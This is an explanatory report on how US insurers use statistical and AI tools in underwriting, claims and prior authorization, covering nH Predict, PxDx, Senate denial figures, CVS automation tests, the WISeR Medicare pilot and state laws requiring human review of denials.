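# Oversight of AI in insurance underwriting and claims decisions

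## How insurers make decisions and where AI enters

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays for the losses of a few. In underwriting, it decides whether to insure someone and on what terms. In claims adjudication, it decides whether to pay a claim and how much. Health insurers also conduct utilization review, which checks whether care is medically necessary. When this check happens before the patient gets the care, it is called prior authorization. A decision is adverse when the insurer refuses, ends or reduces coverage, raises its price, or denies all or part of a claim.

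Insurers have used statistical models in underwriting and claims decisions for decades, and they now also use newer forms of AI. Several checks can catch wrong or unfair decisions. Employees review cases, specialists test models for accuracy and discrimination, insurers explain their decisions, customers appeal or sue, and regulators examine companies. How much these checks can catch depends on where in the process the software is used and how much it decides without a person.

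### Models along the path from quote to payment

The standard model of insurance pricing is the generalized linear model (GLM). An actuary fits it to past claims and gets a multiplier for each rating factor. If the base cost is $600 a year and the multipliers are 1.5 for a young driver, 1.2 for a city address and 0.9 for a clean record, the expected cost is 600 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9, or $972. (The factors multiply because the logarithm of expected cost is a sum of terms, one per factor.) Anyone with the table of multipliers can redo the calculation by hand.

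Other machine-learning models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, find combinations of factors in the data that nobody specified. They can predict better than a GLM, but their predictions can't be read from a short table. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a claim file. Agentic AI takes several steps toward a goal without human input at each one. For example, it can look up a policy, update a record and send a payment.

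Dana, an invented customer, wants to insure her car. She enters her details on an insurer's website, where a generative chatbot may answer her questions. The insurer adds her driving record, data on the vehicle and, where state law allows, a score derived from her credit history. A generalized linear model (GLM) uses these data to produce a quote. During underwriting, generative AI may first extract the relevant facts from the paperwork. Fixed rules or a machine-learning model may then approve an ordinary application automatically or refer an unusual one to an underwriter. The insurer then sets the final premium, usually with a GLM again.

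Some months later another driver hits Dana's parked car, and she uploads photographs. One model estimates the damage from the images, another picks out claims simple enough for a fast track, and a third scores the claim for signs of fraud. An adjuster reads the file, which may include a machine-written summary, and pays the claim in full, pays part of it or refuses it. An AI agent could in principle handle the whole claim, from the photographs to the decision.

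Under the Affordable Care Act, a health insurer selling Dana an individual major medical policy cannot turn her down or charge her more because she is ill. The decisions that can hurt her come later, such as whether to cover a scan her doctor requests. Software extracts the facts from her medical record, and a model may compare them with clinical criteria. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues report that one insurer described a model that approves a request or passes it to a person, but never denies it. Patients have sued over other tools, including nH Predict and PxDx, that they say led to denials.

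Regulators sort these systems by how far they take over the decision. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, has drafted definitions for a questionnaire on insurers' AI. In the draft of late August 2026, published in NAIC (2026), the three degrees are these:

- **Support:** the system gives a person information and suggests no decision. A summary of Dana's claim file is an example.
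- **Augment:** the system suggests an answer to a person who decides, for instance a settlement figure that an adjuster can accept or change.
- **Automate:** no person intervenes. An online applicant gets a life insurance policy, or a refusal, from software alone.

Under the draft, only systems that augment or automate count as having a direct impact on consumers. But a summary that omits the only doctor's note supporting treatment can also push a reviewer toward a denial, even if it makes no recommendation. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, raised a similar point with regulators in August 2026. He asked whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question the result when AI extracts medical records or summarizes claims.

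Whether a GLM counts as AI is also disputed. In July 2026, the American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to leave GLMs out of the questionnaire, arguing that they are transparent and already covered by existing controls. The regulators' draft keeps them in, in separate columns, because a transparent model can still discriminate unfairly. The regulators have the stronger argument. The choice of definition also changes every count of how many insurers "use AI".

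### How many insurers use AI

State regulators have surveyed four lines of insurance. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) gives the figures for auto, home and life, and *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives those for health.

| Line | Results published | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or explore AI | GLMs counted as AI | Pricing and underwriting models that automate decisions |
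|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No | 38% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No | 47% |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes | 48% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes | No comparable figure |

The headline percentages include companies that were only considering AI as well as those already using it. Among health insurers, 84% (78 of 93) were already using it, according to a survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (NAIC, 2025). Life insurers report the least use even when companies only considering AI are included, so the gap between them and auto insurers was, if anything, larger than the table suggests. Comparisons between lines of insurance are also shaky because the auto and health results are more than two years apart. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work, conceded that the delay skews the numbers, according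 to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*.

Use also varies by task. In the auto survey, 70% of companies reported using AI in claims and 2% in loss prevention, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Of 93 health insurers, 42 had AI in production for fraud detection, 42 for managing utilization and quality of care, and 31 for claims adjudication. Humphreys gives a higher rate for claims adjudication, 62%, because he excludes companies with no plans to use AI for it.

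In the health survey, 29 of 76 companies selling individual policies had AI in production to review prior authorization requests for approval, but only four had it to review them for denial. The insurers reported these figures themselves, and their answers are not always consistent. Elsewhere in the same report by DeFrain and colleagues, only 18 companies say they have AI in production for any kind of prior authorization.

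When 84 health insurers were asked what share of their AI, excluding generalized linear models (GLMs), makes decisions with no human involved, 54 answered zero and 21 answered 5%. Some of the 54 use no AI in decisions. Even so, health insurers reported much less automation than life and home insurers, who said that nearly half of their pricing and underwriting models automate decisions.

Newer figures are more plentiful but less reliable. In October, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reported a Moody's study finding that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers have AI in production across core operations. Yet in July, the consultancy Capgemini found that most property and casualty insurers, which cover cars and homes, were still at the pilot stage (Rodriguez, 2026, *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage*). The findings may differ partly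 because of who answered. In a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives, top executives saw more AI progress than managers one level down, with a 22-point gap between them (Insurance Business, 2026, *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do*).

By late 2026 insurers regularly used generative AI to prepare decisions. Imsirovic told regulators that insurers mostly use AI in underwriting to turn loose documents into structured data, and in claims to write summaries for adjusters. He said agents were still mostly in early pilots, with live uses in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions. He based this on conversations with insurers, since AM Best does not formally collect such data, but other accounts are consistent with his. *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (Beinsure, 2026) reports a 2026 survey for the software vendor Sapiens in which 87% of respondents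 called agentic AI a priority and 16% had adopted it. In November the head of ACORD Solutions Group, an insurance data company, still spoke of insurers beginning to look toward agents (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*). Allstate already runs a customer service agent and plans to introduce a personal assistant that discusses customers' coverage needs in early 2027 (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). None of these accounts describes agents denying claims on their own at any scale, though an insurer doing so would have little reason to publicize it.

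The technology is no longer the obstacle for insurers. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England on agent tools across all industries, which found that the number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. He attributed insurers' slower pace partly to caution about operations and regulation.

### Who oversees which decision

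States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. Each state's insurance department licenses insurers, oversees their rates, examines their conduct and takes complaints. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) cannot make law. Its members decide individually whether to adopt its texts, and nearly 30 had adopted its model bulletin on AI by May 2025.

State insurance regulation covers two large groups of patients only partly or not at all. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, regulates Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Federal law displaces state rules for these plans except on licensing and solvency. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which the US Department of Labor enforces, governs health plans from private employers. If the employer buys a policy from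 an insurer, state insurance rules still apply to that insurer. Most workers with employer coverage, however, are in plans whose claims the employer pays from its own funds. State insurance law does not apply to those plans, even when an insurer processes the claims and prints its name on the card.

A patient's options after a denial depend largely on the type of coverage. Suppose an insurer uses the same software for all its business and refuses the same scan to three people. The first bought her own policy, so she can complain to her state's insurance department and, in many states, sue for damages if the insurer acted in bad faith. The second is in a plan that his employer funds. He appeals within the plan and can then sue under ERISA, but if he wins, he generally gets the benefit and perhaps legal fees, with no compensation for harm the delay did to his health. ERISA imposes the same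 limit on workers whose employer bought a policy. The third is in Medicare Advantage and must go through a federal appeals process before a judge will hear him on coverage. The denial letter should explain how to appeal, but a patient who looks for help elsewhere can easily start with an agency that has no power over the plan.

The split also leaves gaps in the evidence. The NAIC's health survey covered student plans and comprehensive policies on which the insurer bears the risk, but not employers' self-funded plans or Medicare Advantage, where patients sued over nH Predict.

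### Fair and unfair price differences

Insurers may lawfully treat people differently, since classifying customers by risk is the core of their business. State law has long forbidden unfair discrimination, which in insurance means treating people of similar risk differently without actuarial grounds. Disparate impact, a separate concept, is a worse outcome for a protected group, such as a racial group, from a rule that does not mention the group.

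An example with made-up numbers shows the difference between them. An insurer sorts drivers by credit score and charges each driver the average annual claims cost for their score category, which is $1,200 for low scores and $800 for high scores. In group A, 60% of drivers have low scores, so the average premium is 0.6 × $1,200 + 0.4 × $800 = $1,040. In group B, 20% do, so the average premium is 0.2 × $1,200 + 0.8 × $800 = $880.

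The insurer meets the traditional standard because every driver pays the expected cost of her class and the model contains no data on group membership. Group A still pays $160 more on average, which is a disparate impact. If the insurer instead charges one low-score driver $1,350 rather than $1,200 because it infers from its data that she rarely shops around, that is unfair discrimination in the traditional sense, whichever group she belongs to, because her risk has not changed.

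Insurers and critics disagree about whether the $160 is a problem. Insurers argue that dropping an accurate factor makes low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones. Critics reply that credit scores can carry past disadvantages into current prices, and that predicting cost does not by itself justify using a factor. Traditional rate law lets insurers use an accurate factor unless the state bans it, and some states do ban credit scores in auto insurance. Colorado has gone further, with a statute that defines unfair discrimination in terms of protected classes. More data and more flexible models make the dispute more important, because a model can combine variables that look harmless individually into a proxy for race.

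### Speed, cost and the repeated error

Insurers argue first that automation reduces delays. *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the average time to resolve a claim at 22.3 days for auto and about 23.9 for home. Software that reads documents and routes files lets a company handle more claims without more staff. Automation can also make valuations more consistent, because a fixed model gives the same figure for identical inputs, while two adjusters may value the same dented door differently. Models can search millions of bills for duplicates and suspicious patterns, which no team of people could do. In health insurance, proponents add that patients get faster approvals, and an approval in minutes instead of days matters to someone in pain. These gains are plausible, but there is less evidence of savings. Recamara reports that most companies in the Moody's study do not consistently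 track the return on their AI.

The main worry is that the promised consistency also means repeating the same mistakes. An adjuster who misreads a policy clause gets her own files wrong, but a misreading built into a model affects every claim that involves the clause. A tool that wrongly denies 1% of 400,000 claims makes 4,000 errors, and most of them may affect people with the same condition or type of policy. With agents, Imsirovic warned, one error can cause others and spread through a workflow before anyone can intervene.

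The damage can also spread beyond one company, because a flaw in a widely used product reaches customers of every insurer that bought it. Outside firms built 54% of the pricing and underwriting models that life insurers reported to regulators. Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program, who represents consumers at the NAIC, says AI often works well but is already causing harm, above all in health insurance, according to Insurance Business' *NAIC highlights AI challenges in health insurance sector*.

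A model's systematic error is easier to find than scattered human mistakes because it leaves a pattern in the insurer's records, and a single correction can fix every later case. But someone has to look for the pattern, and customers can't do so because each sees only her own denial.

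## How claim-review tools lead to denials

Software can cause a denial without issuing it, by determining which cases reach a doctor, when they arrive, and which problems are already flagged. Insurers rarely publish how this works. The best-known tools became public because patients sued, documents leaked or Congress demanded records, so most of the available detail is about a few companies.

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing-home stay

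After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient often goes from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy. Medicare can cover up to 100 days there, but only while the patient needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. To judge when that need ends, UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, uses naviHealth, a company its parent UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Staff at naviHealth use a prediction tool called nH Predict.

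The tool compares a new patient with earlier ones. The company says the tool considers cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Denied by AI* (2023), by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, also lists diagnosis, age and living situation, and reports that the database covers about six million earlier patients.

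The resulting report on the patient covers likely gains in function, hours of therapy, risk of returning to the hospital, help needed at home, where similar patients went next, and an estimated length of stay, according to a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). One report, for a patient admitted in June 2019, projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

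Once staff have the report, the process runs like this:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, plans the discharge and sets a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. The prediction helps to set that date.
2. For the review, the coordinator collects the facility's records. She can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director, but she cannot deny coverage.
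3. The medical director, a physician, compares the records with Medicare's criteria and decides.
4. If the decision is to stop, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage stating the last covered day, normally at least two days ahead. She can appeal, leave, or stay and risk paying the bill herself.

UnitedHealth and the patients suing it disagree about how freely staff can depart from the prediction. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a planning aid that lets staff order equipment or arrange home care in time. It says coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment and medical directors do not rely on the tool. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization reviews since May 2023. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators per doctor, so the coordinators' choices about what to refer, and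 when, shape most of what the doctors see.

In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) allege that the predictions dictate coverage in practice. They claim that the company does not let employees deviate from the predictions, and disciplines or fires those who do. By their account, coverage stopped after about 19 days for Gene Lokken, 14 for Glennette Kell, 10 for Carol Clemens and 8 for Darlene Buckner. Frank Perry was admitted four times, and each time the insurer stopped paying after 10 to 19 days.

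These short stays fit the plaintiffs' account but are weak evidence for it, because the lawyers chose the patients and people with similar injuries may recover in similar times. Staff targets would be stronger evidence. In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported in STAT that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applies to the average of a caseload, a coordinator can let one patient stay longer than that but must offset the long stay with shorter ones.

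The lawsuit may settle who decides to end coverage. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had also told the court that thousands of employees, including coordinators and doctors, took part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. That seems to conflict with the claim that only physicians decide, although "taking part" could mean only preparing the file.

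Even in UnitedHealth's version, the prediction has a good deal of influence because it helps set the date of the doctor's review. A review on day 17 can end coverage that week, before a review on day 25 would take place. The doctor may never see the prediction that helped determine the timing.

An accurate prediction can do harm here too. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 32 days of care. The average is 17, so a tool that predicts 17 days for each of them is exactly right on average. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, four patients lose a total of 26 days that they needed. The harm comes from treating an average as a limit. (The average may itself be too low, if the database includes earlier patients who left because their insurer stopped paying.)

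### PxDx and denials in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a lookup table and makes no predictions. Every medical bill carries a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis, and for certain tests and treatments Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify them. If the diagnosis on the bill is on the list, the claim goes through. Otherwise, the software puts the claim in a batch for a company doctor, who can sign the denials together.

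In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, and a former Cigna doctor said he could clear 50 cases in ten seconds. One patient whose claim was denied, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test.

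Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine services, uses simple sorting technology with no AI, and causes no denials of care because the review happens after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient can still end up with the bill. The point about AI is also fair, but it makes little difference to a patient whose claim is flagged.

A better defense would be that a doctor has nothing to read when two codes plainly do not match. That is probably right in many cases, because the mismatch is a typing error that the clinic can correct. But a patient can have an unusual reason for a common test, and that reason is in her medical record, which nobody can read in 1.2 seconds. Patients suing Cigna in California argue that a doctor's signature given that quickly is not a real medical review.

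The important decision in PxDx is what goes on the list, because adding a test can increase denials without changing how the software works. ProPublica reported that Cigna once considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, and estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

### Denial rates at three insurers

The fullest figures on denials in post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) come from the Senate subcommittee. Its Democratic majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. These companies cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. The staff counted prior authorization requests and initial denials for three kinds of facility: skilled nursing facilities; inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy; and long-term acute care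 hospitals, which treat very ill patients for long periods.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute** | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **Humana, all post-acute** | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
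| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| **CVS, all post-acute** | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

(The combined rates for Humana and CVS follow from the subcommittee's request counts and denial rates for each kind of facility.)

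UnitedHealthcare's denials rose from roughly 22,000 in 2019 to 74,000 in 2022. Its denial rate across all types of care rose slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who saw only the overall rate would have missed the change. The subcommittee therefore asked Medicare to collect denial rates by type of service.

The table also shows that UnitedHealthcare denied a smaller share of post-acute requests than Humana or CVS did, even after the surge. Its denial rate had started far below theirs and nearly caught up.

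### What the rise can show about its cause

The patients' lawyers point out that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing alone doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, because other things changed in the same years, including a pandemic during which Medicare relaxed some admission rules.

Between 2019 and 2022, the denial rate for skilled nursing rose by 11.2 percentage points at UnitedHealthcare and 0.9 points at CVS, and fell by 0.8 points at Humana. An industry-wide cause would probably have affected all three, so the reason for UnitedHealthcare's increase is likely internal. But Humana had used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017 and its denial rate stayed fairly low, so hiring naviHealth does not by itself produce a surge.

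Comparing UnitedHealthcare's denial rates across types of facility weakens the case against nH Predict in particular. The company says naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found no evidence to the contrary. Denial rates at those facilities rose by 28 and 30 points, more than in skilled nursing, so the company seems to have become stricter with all three types of facility.

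The Senate figures also cover a somewhat different decision, since they count requests for prior authorization, while most of the plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing these cases. According to UnitedHealth's filing, naviHealth started working for its plans in July 2019, but the subcommittee treats 2022 as its first full year of managing them.

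In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to minutes the subcommittee obtained, reviews became faster and denials increased. The minutes attribute the increase to evidence against approval that reviewers had previously missed. That may be true, because a tool that finds relevant facts should change some decisions. But a tool that searches more thoroughly for reasons to deny than for reasons to approve could also speed up reviews and increase denials. Determining which explanation is right would require a fresh review of the cases.

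The measured increase in denials also depends on the starting year. The subcommittee reports that Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such stays. But Humana had relaxed some of its requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic, and measured from 2019, the increase is 7%. The subcommittee's staff found no evidence of how far Humana used predictive tools in its denials, so any effect of the training may not have involved AI.

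On this evidence, UnitedHealthcare deliberately tightened its reviews, and nH Predict was at most one part of that. UnitedHealth has the data to test directly whether staff follow the tool's predictions. If they do, coverage should end on or just after the projected day far more often than the patients' recovery would explain.

### How many denials were wrong

A high denial rate may mean that an insurer is too strict or that doctors request too much. Telling which requires reviewing individual cases. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians checked each case against Medicare's rules.

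The reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample had 250 cases, so the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. If the week they sampled was typical, the insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in 2019. Of the payment denials, 18% were for claims that met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

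Some denials occurred because insurers applied clinical criteria stricter than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others occurred because insurers asked for documents they did not need or already had. Wrongly refused payments came largely from staff mistakes and from claims software that the insurer had set up incorrectly or failed to update.

Requests to transfer patients to post-acute care were among the most likely to be wrongly denied. Insurers argued that patients could manage in a cheaper setting when their records showed they could not. In 2022, 30 days of home health visits cost traditional Medicare about $1,907 on average, and a stay in a skilled nursing facility about $14,650, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

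Most of the sampled denials followed the rules, but a substantial minority did not. The study did not separate denials that involved software from those that did not, and it predates UnitedHealthcare's surge and a 2024 rule that restricts the use of criteria stricter than Medicare's. The inspector general has since issued more reports on post-acute denials, and two senators then demanded records from the same three insurers, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

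### Where the insurer sets the cutoff

Many review models produce a probability, for instance a 90% chance that staff would approve a request. The insurer picks a cutoff, automatically approves requests above it, and sends the rest to people who may deny them. Moving the cutoff changes the outcome for patients even though the model stays the same.

In 2019, CVS tested a model it had built for requests to admit patients to hospitals and other facilities. It ran the model on nearly half a million past Medicare Advantage requests at two settings, one that maximized savings and one that maximized automatic approvals. CVS counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought they should have denied. The mistake rate was 1.5% at the savings setting and 2.1% at the approvals setting. That difference added more than $8 million in medical costs and turned a net saving of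 about $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000.

Post-acute care carried the most financial risk. Its mistake rate was 5.2%, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admission requests, but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care. CVS did not deploy the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

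The CVS test counted wrongful approvals as errors and assigned them a cost, but it did not count wrongful denials, because CVS treated its own staff's judgment as correct. If the staff were too strict, a model that matched them perfectly would appear to make no errors.

The sums involved explain why a company would be more careful about approvals. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Both figures cover all its lines of business. Earlier that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because it would lose too much of the savings from denials. Some of the denied care was surely unnecessary, and prior authorization is meant to cut such care. Still, the difference in savings gives an insurer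 a strong reason to send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and people made every denial. The subcommittee's staff accepted that this might be technically true but worried about pressure on reviewers. At CVS, reviewers could see the tools' output in the claim file, although the company said it did not direct them to use it.

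In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim of getting decisions right earlier is sensible, but a company that double-checks only the flagged cases will leave errors uncorrected for patients who are less likely to appeal.

### WISeR: reviewers who earn a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required permission before treatment. In January 2026 the federal agency CMS began a six-year test of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, one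 technology company reviews requests with the help of AI. The six companies are Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

A doctor in these states can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company earns money only for refused requests that qualify. To calculate each payment, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the service in the area, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality.

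Medicare's usual contractors have no such stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. CMS had evidence that prior authorization saves money under that arrangement too. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025) cites earlier, limited programs that contributed to significant reductions in spending on the targeted services. By contrast, auditors paid by results through contingency fees caused denials that left Medicare with a large backlog of appeals, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

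CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak with a clinician. The company loses its payment if it approves the resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it can collect only once per patient for a given service. CMS audits decisions, cuts pay for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a company. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption.

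A company usually loses its payment for a denial only if someone challenges it. If the doctor gives up, the company earns the same amount whether or not the denial was correct. Resubmitting is free but takes staff time, and an approval cancels the company's earlier payment only if the doctor resubmits within 120 days. Appealing is harder. According to DLA Piper, an appeal is available only after the doctor has performed the service and billed for it, so someone must first risk bearing the cost.

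The penalty for poor quality also looks small. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for its records, found that low scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose, with invented dollar amounts, that a company earns $100 per refusal and makes $100,000 from 1,000 sound refusals. It then refuses 200 doubtful requests as well, and its quality score falls enough to cut its payments by 10%. If all 1,200 refusals stand, it earns 1,200 × $90 = $108,000, more than if it had approved the doubtful requests. If doctors get half of the doubtful refusals overturned, it earns $99,000, which is less. The incentive therefore depends less on the model's accuracy than on how many doctors contest refusals, unless CMS uses its stronger powers to withhold payment or end the contract.

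Early records give some cause for concern. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". A rushed launch caused other problems. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. A hospital association in Washington found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. This evidence does not show how many refusals were wrong.

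The first study of the program's effects appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

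This design supports a causal claim much better than the UnitedHealthcare figures do, because states without the program show what would probably have happened anyway. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) notes that use of services outside the program did not change significantly, which also points to WISeR as the cause. He adds that the data include patients who are not in Medicare, so if the program affected only Medicare patients, the drop among them was larger than 15%.

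But besides denials, the drop includes patients still waiting for an answer and doctors who stopped asking. Ohio's reviewer, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, so any early decline there probably had little to do with denials. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of WISeR files, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

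Congress may stop the WISeR program. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for it, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11, 2026.

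## Human review before a denial

Lawmakers have mostly responded to automated denials by requiring a qualified person to make the decision. This protects patients only if that person notices when the software is wrong. The rules specify in detail who the reviewer must be and what she must read, but they set no standard for how many errors she should catch.

### Who must decide

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

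In February 2024, CMS explained that the rule allows plans to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. But a tool does not comply if it bases decisions on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", according to the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals. CMS holds the plan responsible for the tool's compliance even when a vendor supplies it, as the Heart Rhythm Society (2024) reported.

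One of CMS's examples describes a tool much like nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it may not end her coverage because of the prediction alone. It must also establish that she no longer meets the coverage criteria when the care stops. This forbids what the patients' lawyers allege UnitedHealth did, but not the process UnitedHealth describes, in which the prediction helps set the date of a review and a doctor then decides from the records.

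California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law on the subject. The state already reserved denials on grounds of medical necessity for a licensed physician or a competent health professional, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill. SB 1120 mainly adds rules for software, which must use the patient's own history and circumstances, may not rely solely on data about groups, and may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, so a system such as PxDx, which checks bills after treatment, would not be exempt because of its timing. A health plan that willfully breaks the law commits a crime.

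Four other states passed comparable laws in 2025.

| Rule | Who decides a denial | What the decision must rest on | Automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | The patient's history, her doctor's recommendations, clinical notes | Allowed |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent health professional | The provider's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Not clearly barred |
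| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Independent medical judgment, not solely someone else's recommendation | Not barred |
| Maryland HB 820 | A person, because software may not deny, delay or modify care | The patient's history and circumstances, not group data alone | Not barred |
| Nebraska LB 77 | A person, because AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | More than the algorithm's output | Not barred |
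| Texas SB 815 | A person, because an automated system may not make the decision even in part | Texas's existing review standards | Not barred |

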